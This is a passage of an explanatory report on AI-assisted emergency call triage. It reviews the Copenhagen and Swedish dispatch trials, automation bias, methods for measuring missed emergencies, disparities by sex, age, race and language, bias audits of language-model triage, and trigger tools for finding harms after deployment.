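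The servers were also too small, so the model processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls received (74.7%). The gaps were spread evenly and did not bias the comparison. But if a model recognises 85.0% of arrests when it is running, and runs for 74.7% of calls, it can raise an alert for only about 63% of all arrests. A centre should include downtime when it calculates how many emergencies its tool catches.

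### The MADLAD trial

The Swedish trial, MADLAD, tested advice on a different decision. Spangler and colleagues tested whether a risk score helped dispatchers in Uppsala and Västmanland pick the sickest waiting patient when an ambulance became free. The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024, and the results appeared in March 2026.

All the patients were adults whom a nurse had already assessed by phone and judged to need an ambulance without lights and siren. The score came from a set of decision trees, each of which corrected some of the errors of the trees before it. The trees used 2,367 pieces of information. Most were words and pairs of words from the nurse's notes (1,432) or answers to the protocol's questions (861), and the rest included age, sex, location and time of day. The model estimated the chance of four outcomes, which counted towards the score in these proportions:

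| Predicted outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Crew finds a problem with airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness | 4 |
| Ambulance drives to hospital with lights and siren | 2 |
| Patient needs treatment or other measures from the crew | 1 |
| Hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days | 1 |

When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen, and the server randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In one group, the screen marked the patient with the highest score, in red if the model was confident and in orange if it was less so. In the other, the server calculated the scores but hid them. In both groups, the dispatcher could override the score and, before deciding, talked to the nurses who had taken the calls.

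The analysis covered 1,245 situations and 2,764 patients. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to a patient who later had the highest early warning score or tied for it.

| Method of choosing | Ambulance went to the sickest patient |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| Dispatcher without the score | 62.5% |
| Dispatcher with the score | 68.3% |
| Following the score every time (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

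Dispatchers did 12.6 percentage points better than chance with the score and 6.8 points better without it. The improvement was barely statistically significant (odds ratio 1.28, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.63). Results were similar when the researchers judged patients by the four outcomes the model predicts (69.6% with the score, 63.0% without), which they could do at only one of the two sites.

The Swedish dispatchers followed their tool far more than dispatchers in Copenhagen seem to have followed theirs. When they could see the scores, they sent the ambulance to the highest-scoring patient in 80.9% of situations, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't. The tasks were very different, which may explain the contrast. A Swedish dispatcher asked for the advice, was choosing between two or more apparently similar patients, and could discuss the choice with a colleague. A Copenhagen dispatcher got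 an unrequested alert in the middle of a call, and following it would have meant changing their mind about what was wrong with the patient.

When Swedish dispatchers overrode the score, they did worse on average than if they had followed it. They overrode it in about 126 of 660 situations, and following it every time would have sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in about 26 more situations. Some of those overrides may still have been right. A nurse who suspected a stroke had good reason to put that patient first, even though a stroke may barely affect the early warning score.

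The colours had almost no effect on how often dispatchers followed the advice. They followed it in 81.7% of high-confidence situations, where the model's choice was correct 78.5% of the time, and in 80.3% of low-confidence situations, where it was correct 67.4% of the time. A diversion tool that relies on a "low confidence" label to make dispatchers more careful could have the same problem.

Dispatchers with the score also decided faster. The median time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. That is a benefit if their decisions were just as good, as the main result suggests. It may also mean that they discussed the patients less, which would be a worry with a less accurate tool.

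Spangler and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their trial. They stopped before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They estimated missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and changing the starting number could change whether the main result was significant. They also suspect that dispatchers sometimes repeated the comparison when the score was hidden, because more situations were in the group with the score than chance would suggest (969 against 876 before exclusions). They excluded 350 comparisons that broke the rules, and 250 more because a patient opted out. They also retrained the model twice, once because its predictions seemed to be getting worse. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias, and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns".

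The trial's most important limit for diversion is that the researchers deliberately left out patients whom nurses had referred away from ambulance care, because a wrong decision about them would have been more dangerous. Everyone in the trial was in the queue for an ambulance, so the worst outcome of bad advice was a longer wait. The trial therefore did not test whether a score can safely help decide who gets no ambulance.

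### Alerts that raise urgency and prompts that lower it

The Copenhagen tool could only raise a call's urgency, whereas diversion prompts, like the ones Seattle's dispatchers receive, lower it, so following the advice has the opposite effect.

| Advice | If the dispatcher follows it | If the dispatcher ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | Emergency recognised | Emergency may be missed |
| False alert | Unneeded response | No change |
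| Correct diversion prompt | Ambulance stays free | Unneeded response |
| Wrong diversion prompt | Emergency missed | Emergency may still get help |

Both trial teams concluded that dispatchers should follow the tool more often. Blomberg and colleagues wanted to know whether training could improve compliance, and Spangler and colleagues how to build trust. That makes sense for alerts, because following a wrong one usually means sending an unneeded ambulance. But if a centre trained its dispatchers to comply with diversion prompts, it would raise $a$, the chance that they accept a wrong prompt, and so the number of missed emergencies.

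Experience would probably push dispatchers in the same direction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a centre gets 100,000 calls, of which 1,000 are emergencies. The tool prompts dispatchers to divert 100 of the emergencies and 59,400 of the other calls, so only one prompt in 595 is wrong. Copenhagen's dispatchers were used to an alert that was wrong four times out of five, but dispatchers at this centre could go weeks without seeing a wrong prompt, which would give them good reason to stop checking.

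Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's advice even when available information shows that it is wrong. Research in other fields, mainly aviation and medicine, has found that time pressure and complex tasks make this bias worse, and both are common in emergency centres.

### How often people catch advice that is too low

A software fault at a child-abuse hotline provides some of the best evidence on advice that understates a risk. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports to investigate with help from a risk score between 1 and 20, based on county records. For part of the time between August 2016 and December 2017, the system misread some of those records as zero and showed staff the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did.

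Staff often seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations appear to have been justified, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in this range whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others. For the reports that should have carried the strongest recommendation to investigate, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw.

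They weren't simply ignoring the tool. After it arrived, the share of those highest-risk reports that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Most of the errors were small. Staff could look up the correct records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired later would do as well. An ambulance dispatcher usually has only the call to go on. That is enough to catch some errors, such as the "oh" that the Singapore software transcribed as "no". But the call won't help when the caller's account is misleading, because the dispatcher and the tool both rely on it.

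Evidence from telephone triage at Dutch out-of-hours medical services is less reassuring. A nurse enters the caller's answers into a rule-based tool, which suggests an urgency. The nurse can change it, often after asking a supervising doctor. Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, followed 1,833 callers, of whom 305 turned out to have a life-threatening condition. The tool gave 135 of these 305 (44%) a low urgency. After the nurses and doctors made their changes, the number was 140 (46%).

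The nurses changed the urgency of 553 callers, lowering it for 325 and raising it for 228. These changes spared some callers with milder conditions an unnecessarily urgent response, but overall they did not catch more of the serious cases. The tool isn't AI, and its suggestion depends on what the nurse types in, so it was never really independent of the nurse's judgment. The study still shows that a human check may not lower the miss rate, even with a doctor available.

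The result may depend on the complaint. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, studied the same tool in callers with possible strokes and found that nurses' changes to its advice made triage safer. They counted help within three hours as urgent, while Spek and colleagues used a limit of one hour, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

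When a voice agent offers a text link, the caller decides whether to accept the advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* describes a trial in which members of the public judged how urgent a case was before and after using the symptom-checking app Ada. In 29 cases, people who had been right at first got wrong advice, and they changed to a wrong answer in eight of them (28%). When people who had been wrong got correct advice, they changed to the right answer in only 63 of 170 cases (37%). These figures cover all levels of urgency, so they can't be used to estimate how often someone with an emergency would accept a link.

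### Measuring the joint miss rate

A centre can't learn much from how often its dispatchers accept the tool's prompts overall. In the example with 59,500 prompts, dispatchers who accepted 99% would have rejected 595. Those 595 could include all 100 wrong prompts or none of them. The centre has to find the emergencies first and then check what the tool and the dispatcher did with each one. This requires a record of every prompt, override and final decision, which Lee and colleagues also recommend keeping.

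Having dispatchers enter a provisional priority before the prompt appears would let the centre separate the emergencies they would have diverted anyway from those they diverted because of the prompt. Committing to a view first might also make dispatchers less likely to follow a bad suggestion, though it would add a few seconds to each call.

The most direct test is a randomised trial in which the software shows its prompts in half of the calls and hides them in the other half. Unlike the Copenhagen trial, it should include calls for which the tool has no prompt, because a dispatcher may read meaning into a blank screen. This could help if the lack of a prompt made dispatchers more cautious about diverting callers. In the first invented example, halving the 2% rate at which unaided dispatchers divert emergencies would prevent nine diversions, offsetting some of the 40 that the wrong prompts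 added.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 3.8% to 7.8%, such a trial would need about 530 emergencies in each group. If 1 call in 100 is an emergency, that means about 106,000 calls across both groups. The centre would also need a way to find emergencies among the calls that dispatchers diverted. To protect callers, a second dispatcher could review each diversion, as in a staged start.

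Simulated calls would be quicker. The centre could have actors phone in emergencies while the software deliberately shows a wrong prompt, and count how often dispatchers accept it. Fifty such calls would give a rough value for $a$, whereas at the rates in the example the centre would need 50,000 real calls to see 50 wrong prompts. The simulated figure would probably be too low, because dispatchers who know they are being tested tend to be more careful. It would also be too low if wrong prompts were common in the test, since dispatchers would soon learn to distrust the software. The centre should therefore hide a few wrong prompts among many correct ones, spread over several ordinary shifts.

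## Differences in missed emergencies between groups of callers

A centre's overall miss rate can look acceptable while one group of callers fares much worse than the rest. To find out, the centre has to calculate the miss rate separately for each group, such as women and men. It is easier to compare how many calls the system diverts from each group, or how many of those diverted calls were emergencies. But both of these can be equal when the miss rates are far apart, as in this invented example:

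| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Diverted calls | 4,000 (40%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Missed emergencies | 40 | 40 |
| All emergencies | 800 | 200 |
| False omission rate | 1% | 1% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 20% |

The three rates are linked:

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{diversion rate}\times\text{false omission rate}}{\text{share of calls that were emergencies}}$$

Emergencies are four times as common in group A, so the same 40 misses are a much smaller share of them. Diverted callers in both groups have the same 1% chance of having an emergency, but a person in group B who has an emergency is four times as likely to be turned away. The centre could lower group B's miss rate by diverting fewer of its callers, but it would then send more unneeded responses. When emergencies are more common in one group than another, an imperfect system generally can't make all of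 these rates equal, so the centre has to choose which to equalise. For under-triage, the miss rate is the best choice because it describes the people whom the error harms.

Whether a study finds a difference between groups can depend on which patients it compares. *Short-Term Outcomes and Sex-Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* covers 64,404 patients in Western Australia. Women were less likely than men to get the most urgent rating, even after the researchers matched patients with similar characteristics. But among matched patients who were later diagnosed with acute coronary syndrome or died within 30 days, the ratings of men and women did not differ significantly.

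### Sex and age

In the Yorkshire 999 study, groups of callers had similar false omission rates but different miss rates. The figures below come from the rounded counts that Marincowitz and colleagues published.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who got no ambulance | 16.5% | 15.1% |
| Missed emergencies | 35 of 795 | 35 of 610 |
| False omission rate | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Miss rate | 4.4% | 5.7% |

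The raw difference in miss rates between women and men is small enough to be due to chance. But after adjusting for age, existing illnesses and other factors, the researchers estimated that women's odds of being missed were 1.89 times men's (95% interval 1.09 to 3.26). The adjusted gap is larger than the raw one, probably because dispatchers rarely missed the oldest patients and the women with emergencies were older on average. The true difference in odds could be anywhere from slight to about threefold.

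Nilsbakken and colleagues found almost the same result for severe injuries in Oslo, even though the two studies covered different countries, protocols and conditions. Women in Oslo had 1.81 times men's odds of getting a low priority (interval 1.12 to 2.92).

The pattern doesn't hold for every condition, though. Manten, Hummel and colleagues (2025), in *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes*, followed 1,802 people who phoned a Dutch out-of-hours service about chest pain. The service sent ambulances to about 31% of the women and 34% of the men. Acute coronary syndrome was less common in the women. Among people who had it, triage staff gave the top urgency to 33 of the 46 women (72%) and 34 of the 53 men (64%). Manten and colleagues conclude that triage may be too cautious for women. The same figures could mean that it isn't cautious enough for men. With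 so few cases, the difference may also be due to chance.

The difference between women and men in missed strokes may arise after the emergency call. Moghib and Meshref, in *Sex-based inequities in prehospital stroke identification*, pooled 16 studies with nearly 1.2 million patients. Women were 8% less likely than men to have their stroke correctly identified before they reached hospital, but dispatchers' coding of the calls did not differ significantly between the sexes.

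Older patients can be more or less likely to be missed than younger ones. In Yorkshire, each extra year of age cut the odds of a miss by about 5%, so a 60-year-old had nearly three times the odds of an otherwise similar 80-year-old, possibly because the pandemic card listed being 65 or over as a high-risk factor. In Oslo, by contrast, patients over 66 had 1.7 times the odds of being missed that younger adults had, and 7.7 times the odds for children.

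The Oslo figures are adjusted for the type of accident, which can hide part of a gap between groups. Older people are often hurt in low falls, which dispatchers tend to under-triage, and 79% of the low-priority patients with low falls were elderly. Comparing only people who had the same type of accident leaves out this reason for missing older patients. A centre should therefore publish each group's raw miss rate to show the full gap, along with the adjusted odds to help explain it.

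### Race and deprivation

The Yorkshire researchers could not compare miss rates by ethnicity. Of the 70 patients whom dispatchers missed, about 45 were White and 20 had no recorded ethnicity. The remaining counts were too small to publish under privacy rules. Ethnicity was unknown for 19% of all callers and 27% of those who died or needed organ support, so the researchers left it out of their models.

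The missing records are a bigger problem than the suppressed counts. About 375 of the patients with emergencies had no recorded ethnicity, compared with about 80 in all recorded minority groups combined. About 15 of the 80 were Black. Even if dispatchers had missed none of those 15, the true miss rate for Black patients could plausibly have been as high as 18%.

Better evidence on race comes from hospitals, where triage staff can see the patient. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) analysed 249,829 visits to seven American emergency departments. Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent triage scores than White patients. Yet doctors evaluated them more intensively than White patients with the same main symptom, which suggests that some of their scores were not urgent enough. *Emergency Department Wait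 Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* found that staff at one American hospital were less likely to start a priority assessment for Black patients, Hispanic patients and those with limited English. These results justify checking dispatch for the same problem, but they can't be used to estimate how often dispatch misses emergencies.

In Yorkshire, dispatchers missed about 7% of emergencies among patients from the most deprived fifth of areas, and between 4% and 5% elsewhere. The difference could be due to chance, or to callers from deprived areas being younger. *Ambulance service recognition of health inequalities and activities for reduction* cites evidence that English patients in deprived areas are more likely to get telephone advice alone. This difference in diversion rates doesn't by itself show that the service misses more of their emergencies.

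A miss rate based only on triaged calls leaves out people who hang up before anyone assesses them. Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026), in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*, studied 187,665 calls to NHS 111 from the Bradford area. By their counts, 11.2% of callers from the most deprived fifth of areas hung up before triage, compared with 7.5% from the least deprived fifth. Of all those who hung up, 5.8% went to an emergency department within three days with a problem that needed one. An AI agent that answers immediately might narrow the gap between these areas, if long waits are the reason callers hang up.

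### Callers with limited command of the local language

The little research on language barriers has mostly covered cardiac arrest. ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA recognition ScR 2024 data tables* (2024), from the international committee that reviews resuscitation research, list only two studies of how language barriers affect recognition of cardiac arrest.

Sanko, Feng and colleagues listened to 597 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests in Los Angeles for *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2021). The reviewers judged that the caller had limited English in 61 of them. The city replaced the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) with its own, simpler protocol between the two periods studied.

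| | MPDS, fluent English | MPDS, limited English | New protocol, fluent English | New protocol, limited English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 73% | 73% | 78% | 91% |
| Median time to recognition | 104 seconds | 175 seconds | 70 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Chest compressions began with phone instructions | 50% | 27% | 60% | 63% |

Under the MPDS, a centre that compared only miss rates would have found no gap. But dispatchers took more than a minute longer to recognise the arrest when the caller had limited English, and those patients were about half as likely to get chest compressions with the dispatcher's help. In a cardiac arrest, that delay could matter as much as a wrong priority. A centre testing a voice agent should therefore measure both how long callers in each group take to reach a dispatcher and how many never reach one.

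Under the new protocol, dispatchers asked fewer questions and treated vague answers about breathing as a possible sign of cardiac arrest. They used interpreters about as often as before, so interpreters probably don't explain the improvement. The evidence is limited because this was a before-and-after study in one city with only 61 such callers, and survival did not change.

An Australian study, *I'm sorry, my English not very good* (2021), found a smaller delay. It compared 50 cardiac arrest calls that had a language barrier with 100 that did not. Dispatchers took a median of 103 seconds to recognise the arrest in the first group and 85 in the second. Getting the address took 29 seconds in the first group and 14 in the second. The groups did not differ in the share of arrests recognised or in survival.

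Interpreters can help, but the review *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* warns that three-way calls take time and can disrupt the dispatcher's relationship with the caller. An AI agent that speaks the caller's language could avoid that delay if it triages as well in that language as in English. The centre would need to test each language separately.

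None of these figures includes people who don't call. Callers with limited English made about 10% of the Los Angeles calls, although 19% of the city's residents have limited English. In a small survey, *Impact of Primary Spoken Language as a Social Determinant of Health*, nearly three quarters of Spanish-speaking respondents expected some problem with calling 911, for reasons including language, cost and immigration status. If a badly designed voice agent discouraged more of these people from calling, the centre's measured miss rate might fall.

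### How AI can add to a gap

Speech recognition works worse for some voices than others. *TRIDENT* (2025), which proposes an emergency triage system for Caribbean accents, cites an older test in which five commercial products got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. It also reports that OpenAI's Whisper Large had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois. A smaller version of Whisper still had an error rate of 30% after being trained on Patois recordings.

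The researchers who ran the Patois test estimated how the word error rate falls with the model's size *M* and the amount of training data *D*:

$$\text{word error rate}=158.06\times M^{-0.255}\times D^{-0.269}$$

*TRIDENT* concludes that adding data helps more than using a bigger model, but the difference is small. Doubling the data would cut errors by 17%, and doubling the model's size would cut them by 16%. A supplier would have to double either one about four times to halve the error rate.

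Children's speech is also harder to transcribe. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested systems that transcribe individual speech sounds and found that a Whisper model made 12 to 16 more errors per 100 sounds for speakers under 20 than for adults. A child who calls because a parent has collapsed may therefore be among the hardest callers for a voice agent to understand.

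Suppose an agent transfers a call when it detects the word "crash", and it misrecognizes each word at the rates from the older commercial test. It would miss a single mention 19% of the time for White callers and 35% of the time for Black callers. If the caller says the word twice and the errors are independent, the miss rates fall to about 4% and 12%, but the ratio between them rises from less than two to more than three. In practice, the software would probably make the same mistake on the same voice twice, so repetition would help less.

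A high word error rate doesn't always lead to a high miss rate, because misses also depend on what the agent does when it can't understand the caller. In New Orleans, any answer other than "yes" sends the caller back to the queue for a dispatcher. Under that rule, many garbled answers would cause extra transfers rather than missed emergencies. The dangerous errors produce a clear but wrong sentence, such as a "no" the caller never said.

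An agent may also judge a caller by how they sound. In *Calm down*, Perera and Riou discuss how dispatchers can misread the competence, confidence and emotional state of callers with certain accents. Software that transfers a call when it detects anxiety in the voice could make similar mistakes, so a supplier that claims its software can detect anxiety should publish its results by accent and language.

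Even a perfect transcript may not contain the words the system is designed to detect. One caller says a man "can't breathe", while another says his chest is "rattling" or uses an expression translated from another language. A keyword list built from one community's calls may not include phrases that another uses. A model trained on a wide range of calls could do better than a fixed list, but only if its training data includes enough callers from each group.

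Many callers are describing someone else's emergency. In the Copenhagen recordings, dispatchers and the AI model both recognised far fewer cardiac arrests when the caller couldn't get to the patient. Groups are also harder to choose when the caller isn't the patient, because speech recognition depends on the caller's voice, while the emergencies a protocol misses depend on the patient's age and condition. If a teenager with a strong accent calls for a grandmother, a centre that records only the patient's details can't tell whether the accent contributed to a missed emergency. Centres should record whether the caller is the patient and what language the caller spoke.

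A model trained on dispatchers' past priorities can repeat their under-triage. If dispatchers used to give women with a certain complaint too low a priority, the model will learn to do the same. Training on a different outcome doesn't necessarily solve this. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites an American algorithm that used the cost of past care as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as less ill than equally sick White patients. A dispatch model trained on hospital admission or treatment could be biased in the same way if some groups find it harder to get care.

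*A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* reports that a Danish model recognised strokes better than call-takers did, for both sexes and across age groups. Recognition can improve for everyone while the gap between groups stays as wide as before, so the centre needs each group's miss rate with and without the tool. Spangler and colleagues planned to check the Swedish risk score by age and sex.

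### Audits that change only the patient's group

A counterfactual audit gives a model the same case twice and changes only the patient's described group. If the model rates the patient as less urgent when "man" is changed to "woman", the description caused the difference, because everything else stayed the same. The method doesn't require following up patients, so a centre can run it before launch and repeat it after each update.

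Aljohani and colleagues took 352 records from a children's emergency department and added one line to each, such as the family's race, language, housing or insurance. They gave the records to open-source models, which rated urgency on a five-level scale. The prompt explicitly told the models to ignore this kind of information. Here are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model:

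| Line added to the record | Rated less urgent than before | Rated more urgent than before |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Stating that a family spoke English made the model rate 14% of the children as less urgent. Because adding even a line that should make no difference can change the rating, the fair comparison is between two versions of the line. In such comparisons, the model was more cautious with families who needed an interpreter or had no stable home. The gap in under-triage between Black and White children was 1.7 percentage points, or about six of the 352 cases.

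Other models were much less stable. Adding a line about race or language made MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model, lower the urgency in 31% of tests. The general-purpose GPT-OSS-120B did so in 21%, so neither medical training nor a larger size guaranteed consistency. For a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained on triage cases, the figure was only 3%. To check that this version wasn't just ignoring every added line, they added that the child was having a seizure, and it raised the urgency in every case.

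These figures are shares of all cases, not miss rates. Aljohani and colleagues note that they chose well-documented records, changed one characteristic at a time and used stock phrases that real notes might not contain.

In a 2025 audit, Omar and colleagues made 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases. They found that nine language models changed their recommendations based on the patient's race, income, housing, or sexual and gender identity, without medical justification. In another audit that year, Lee, Shang and colleagues found that some triage models treated patients differently depending on their combination of sex and race, a difference that testing either characteristic alone could miss.

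*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) used the method to look for bias in nurses' past decisions. The researchers trained a model to copy the triage scores that nurses had given in Bordeaux, then had another model rewrite each record with the patient's sex swapped. The share of pairs in which the female version got the less urgent score was 1.1 percentage points higher than the share in which the male version did, and 2.2 points higher in a separate American dataset.

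These effects are small, and the researchers caution that they don't prove nurses treated women differently. Swapping the patient's sex changed the score in 8.4% of the French records, but most of those changes cancelled out. When the researchers changed the sex only in the written notes, scores became more urgent on balance, by 10 to 12 points, whether they changed men to women or women to men. Rewriting the notes probably had its own effect, many times larger than the difference between the sexes. An audit should therefore make swaps in both directions, so that such effects can cancel.

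Guerra-Adames and colleagues also retrained the American model on records without any mention of sex. The difference between men's and women's average scores almost disappeared, and the model's agreement with the nurses improved slightly. A model that doesn't receive a patient's sex will automatically pass a sex-swap audit. But it could still miss more emergencies in women than in men if women have different symptoms, and including the patient's sex might have helped it recognise those emergencies.

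An audit of written cases also misses many differences between real calls. Every group's cases use the same words, so the audit can't detect that callers from one group describe a symptom differently. It has no accents, bad phone lines or relatives translating for the patient. The original record may be biased, for example if a nurse asked a woman fewer questions about her chest pain than he or she would have asked a man. Real callers rarely state their race, and a voice agent would react to their speech instead.

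A centre can make its test more like a real call by having people with different accents read the same emergency scripts to the agent over the phone. Suppose it uses 200 scripts, and the agent wrongly diverts 18 only when speakers with accent B read them and 6 only when speakers with accent A do. The miss rate is then 6 percentage points higher for accent B. If accent made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Even a fairly small test can be informative because both groups present the same emergencies. However, the test wouldn't show whether the groups would have chosen different words.

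### Getting enough emergencies to compare

A centre needs many emergencies from each group to compare miss rates in real calls. Suppose the system misses 5% of emergencies overall but 10% in a group one twentieth the size of the rest. The centre needs about 200 emergencies from the small group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Yorkshire recorded about 15 emergencies among Black patients in three months, so it would have taken more than three years to reach 200.

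The obvious remedy is to pool data from several services. Six English ambulance services introduced the same pandemic card, and if the others had handled similar numbers of calls, together they could have reached 200 in about seven months. Pooling would also have made them less likely to have to suppress the counts under privacy rules.

Pooled miss rates can mislead if groups are spread unevenly between services. Suppose one service misses 4% of emergencies in both groups and another misses 12% in both. If 90% of group A's emergencies go to the better service and 90% of group B's go to the worse one, the pooled miss rates are 4.8% and 11.2%, although neither service treats the groups differently. Group B's emergencies are still missed more often, but the remedy is to improve the worse service, not to look for bias in how it triages them. Researchers should therefore compare the groups within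 each service before combining the results.

A centre can also oversample, which means checking a larger share of the diverted callers from small groups. Suppose that it has diverted 10,000 callers, 500 of them from a small group, and can afford to trace 400. A simple random sample would include only about 20 from the small group. If the centre checks 200 from each group instead, the results might look like this:

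| | Small group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted callers | 500 | 9,500 |
| Callers checked | 200 | 200 |
| Emergencies found by checking | 4 | 2 |
| Estimated missed emergencies | 10 | 95 |
| Emergencies that got a response | 90 | 1,805 |
| Estimated miss rate | 10% | 5% |

Each estimate covers all of the group's diverted callers, so the two add up to 105 missed emergencies. The centre found only four emergencies in one group and two in the other, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The overall estimate is also less precise than before because the centre has checked fewer callers from the larger group.

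Oversampling doesn't change how many emergencies occur, so for a group with 15 a year the centre will still need pooled data or several years of records. Both remedies require the centre to know which group each caller belongs to. It can estimate deprivation from an address and have the agent log the language of the call, but it will usually have to get ethnicity from health records. In the Bradford data, those records were missing ethnicity for about a quarter of callers.

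## Finding missed emergencies after deployment

Once an AI system is diverting calls, a centre often learns of a missed emergency by accident, when the family rings again, a hospital doctor complains, or a relative hires a lawyer. Each of these channels reveals only some of the misses.

| How the centre learns of a miss | Misses that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Someone calls again about the patient | Patients who drive to hospital, stay at home or die, and second calls that nobody connects with the first |
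| A nurse sends the call back for an ambulance | Emergencies that the nurse also misses, and callers who never reach a nurse |
| An ambulance or hospital record shows a serious illness | Patients with no record, or with one that staff can't match to the call |
| Staff file an incident report | Errors that no member of staff knows about |
| The patient or family complains | Patients whose families don't realise that anyone made a mistake |
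| An official or a panel investigates a death | Patients who survive |
| The family sues | Nearly all misses, since few families go to court |

Reports and complaints can miss most of the harm caused by hospital care. A review of 5,375 patient records at 14 Dutch hospitals identified 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by care rather than illness. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) found that only 18 of these (3.6%) also appeared in a staff report, a complaint or a legal claim. Reports are probably even less complete for diverted callers, because hospital staff at least see their patients afterwards. Reports and complaints are still worth reading, since another 332 patients in the sample had one about something other than an adverse event the reviewers had found.

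A lawsuit can uncover a single case in great detail, but the public may never learn those details. The ambulance company AMR confidentially settled a wrongful-death suit over a Seattle woman's ten-hour wait for an ambulance, according to EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026). A month later, city officials were considering whether to track ambulance waits, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026).

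### The Swedish trigger tool

Instead of waiting to hear about missed emergencies, a centre can search for them with a trigger tool, a list of recorded events that flag a case for expert review. Hospitals have long used such tools, but Spangler, Edmark and colleagues found none for emergency dispatch and wrote their own for *Using trigger tools to identify triage errors by ambulance dispatch nurses* (2020).

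One study followed 1,089 adults whom dispatch nurses in two Swedish regions had referred to non-emergency care between October 2016 and February 2017. Some had gone to a primary care clinic or a nursing advice line, and others had received only advice. The study did not cover patients whom the nurses had told to travel to an emergency department by means other than an ambulance.

The first trigger was a visit to an emergency department within seven days. Two senior nurses searched the hospital records for these visits. They noted whether each visit concerned the same problem as the call, whether the patient got treatment that a primary care clinic couldn't provide, and whether the hospital admitted the patient. The nurses suspected harm in 32 cases and found another 48 hard to classify. They passed all 80 to a group that included themselves and both centres' medical directors.

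The group looked for harm in the hospital records, then for errors in the call recordings. They counted a case as avoidable harm only if an immediate ambulance could have eased the patient's suffering or improved the outcome, and the dispatcher had failed to ask questions that could have revealed the need for one. Six cases met both conditions.

| Patients to review | Number | Avoidable harms found | Records per harm |
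|---|---|---|---|
| All diverted patients | 1,089 | 6 | 182 |
| Visited an emergency department within 7 days | 258 | 6 | 43 |
| Got treatment beyond primary care | 143 | 6 | 24 |
| Admitted to hospital | 99 | 6 | 17 |

Admission was the most efficient trigger. Using it, reviewers could have found the same six cases by reading fewer than a tenth of the records. It was also one of the easiest to apply. When both nurses reviewed the same month of records, they agreed on 94% of admissions, but on only 78% of judgements about whether the visit was related to the call and 63% of those about the level of treatment.

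Neither region's incident reporting system contained any reports about patients who hadn't been sent an ambulance, although Swedish law requires the regions to have such systems. A review of deaths would also have missed all six cases. The most serious case involved a patient with diverticulitis, an infection of the bowel, whose antibiotics came late and who may have suffered permanent harm. Others involved older people who waited for pain relief.

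In all six cases, the nurses' decision-support software would have led to an ambulance if they had followed it strictly, but they had not used it in three cases and had overridden it in the other three. Andersen and colleagues similarly found in their Danish review that dispatchers had not used the protocol, or had used it wrongly, in 13 of the 18 potentially preventable deaths. A centre with an AI agent could therefore add a trigger that flags every diverted call for which following the written protocol would have meant sending help. This trigger needs no hospital data.

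The six harms were 0.55% of the diverted patients, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 1.2%. This is not the under-triage rate, because the definition of harm leaves out patients who needed an ambulance but whose dispatcher had asked adequate questions. The researchers also excluded 787 of the 1,876 eligible patients (42%), most often for lack of a valid identity number. Dispatchers commonly failed to get a number when someone else called for the patient or the patient was confused or drowsy, so the excluded patients may have included some of the sickest.

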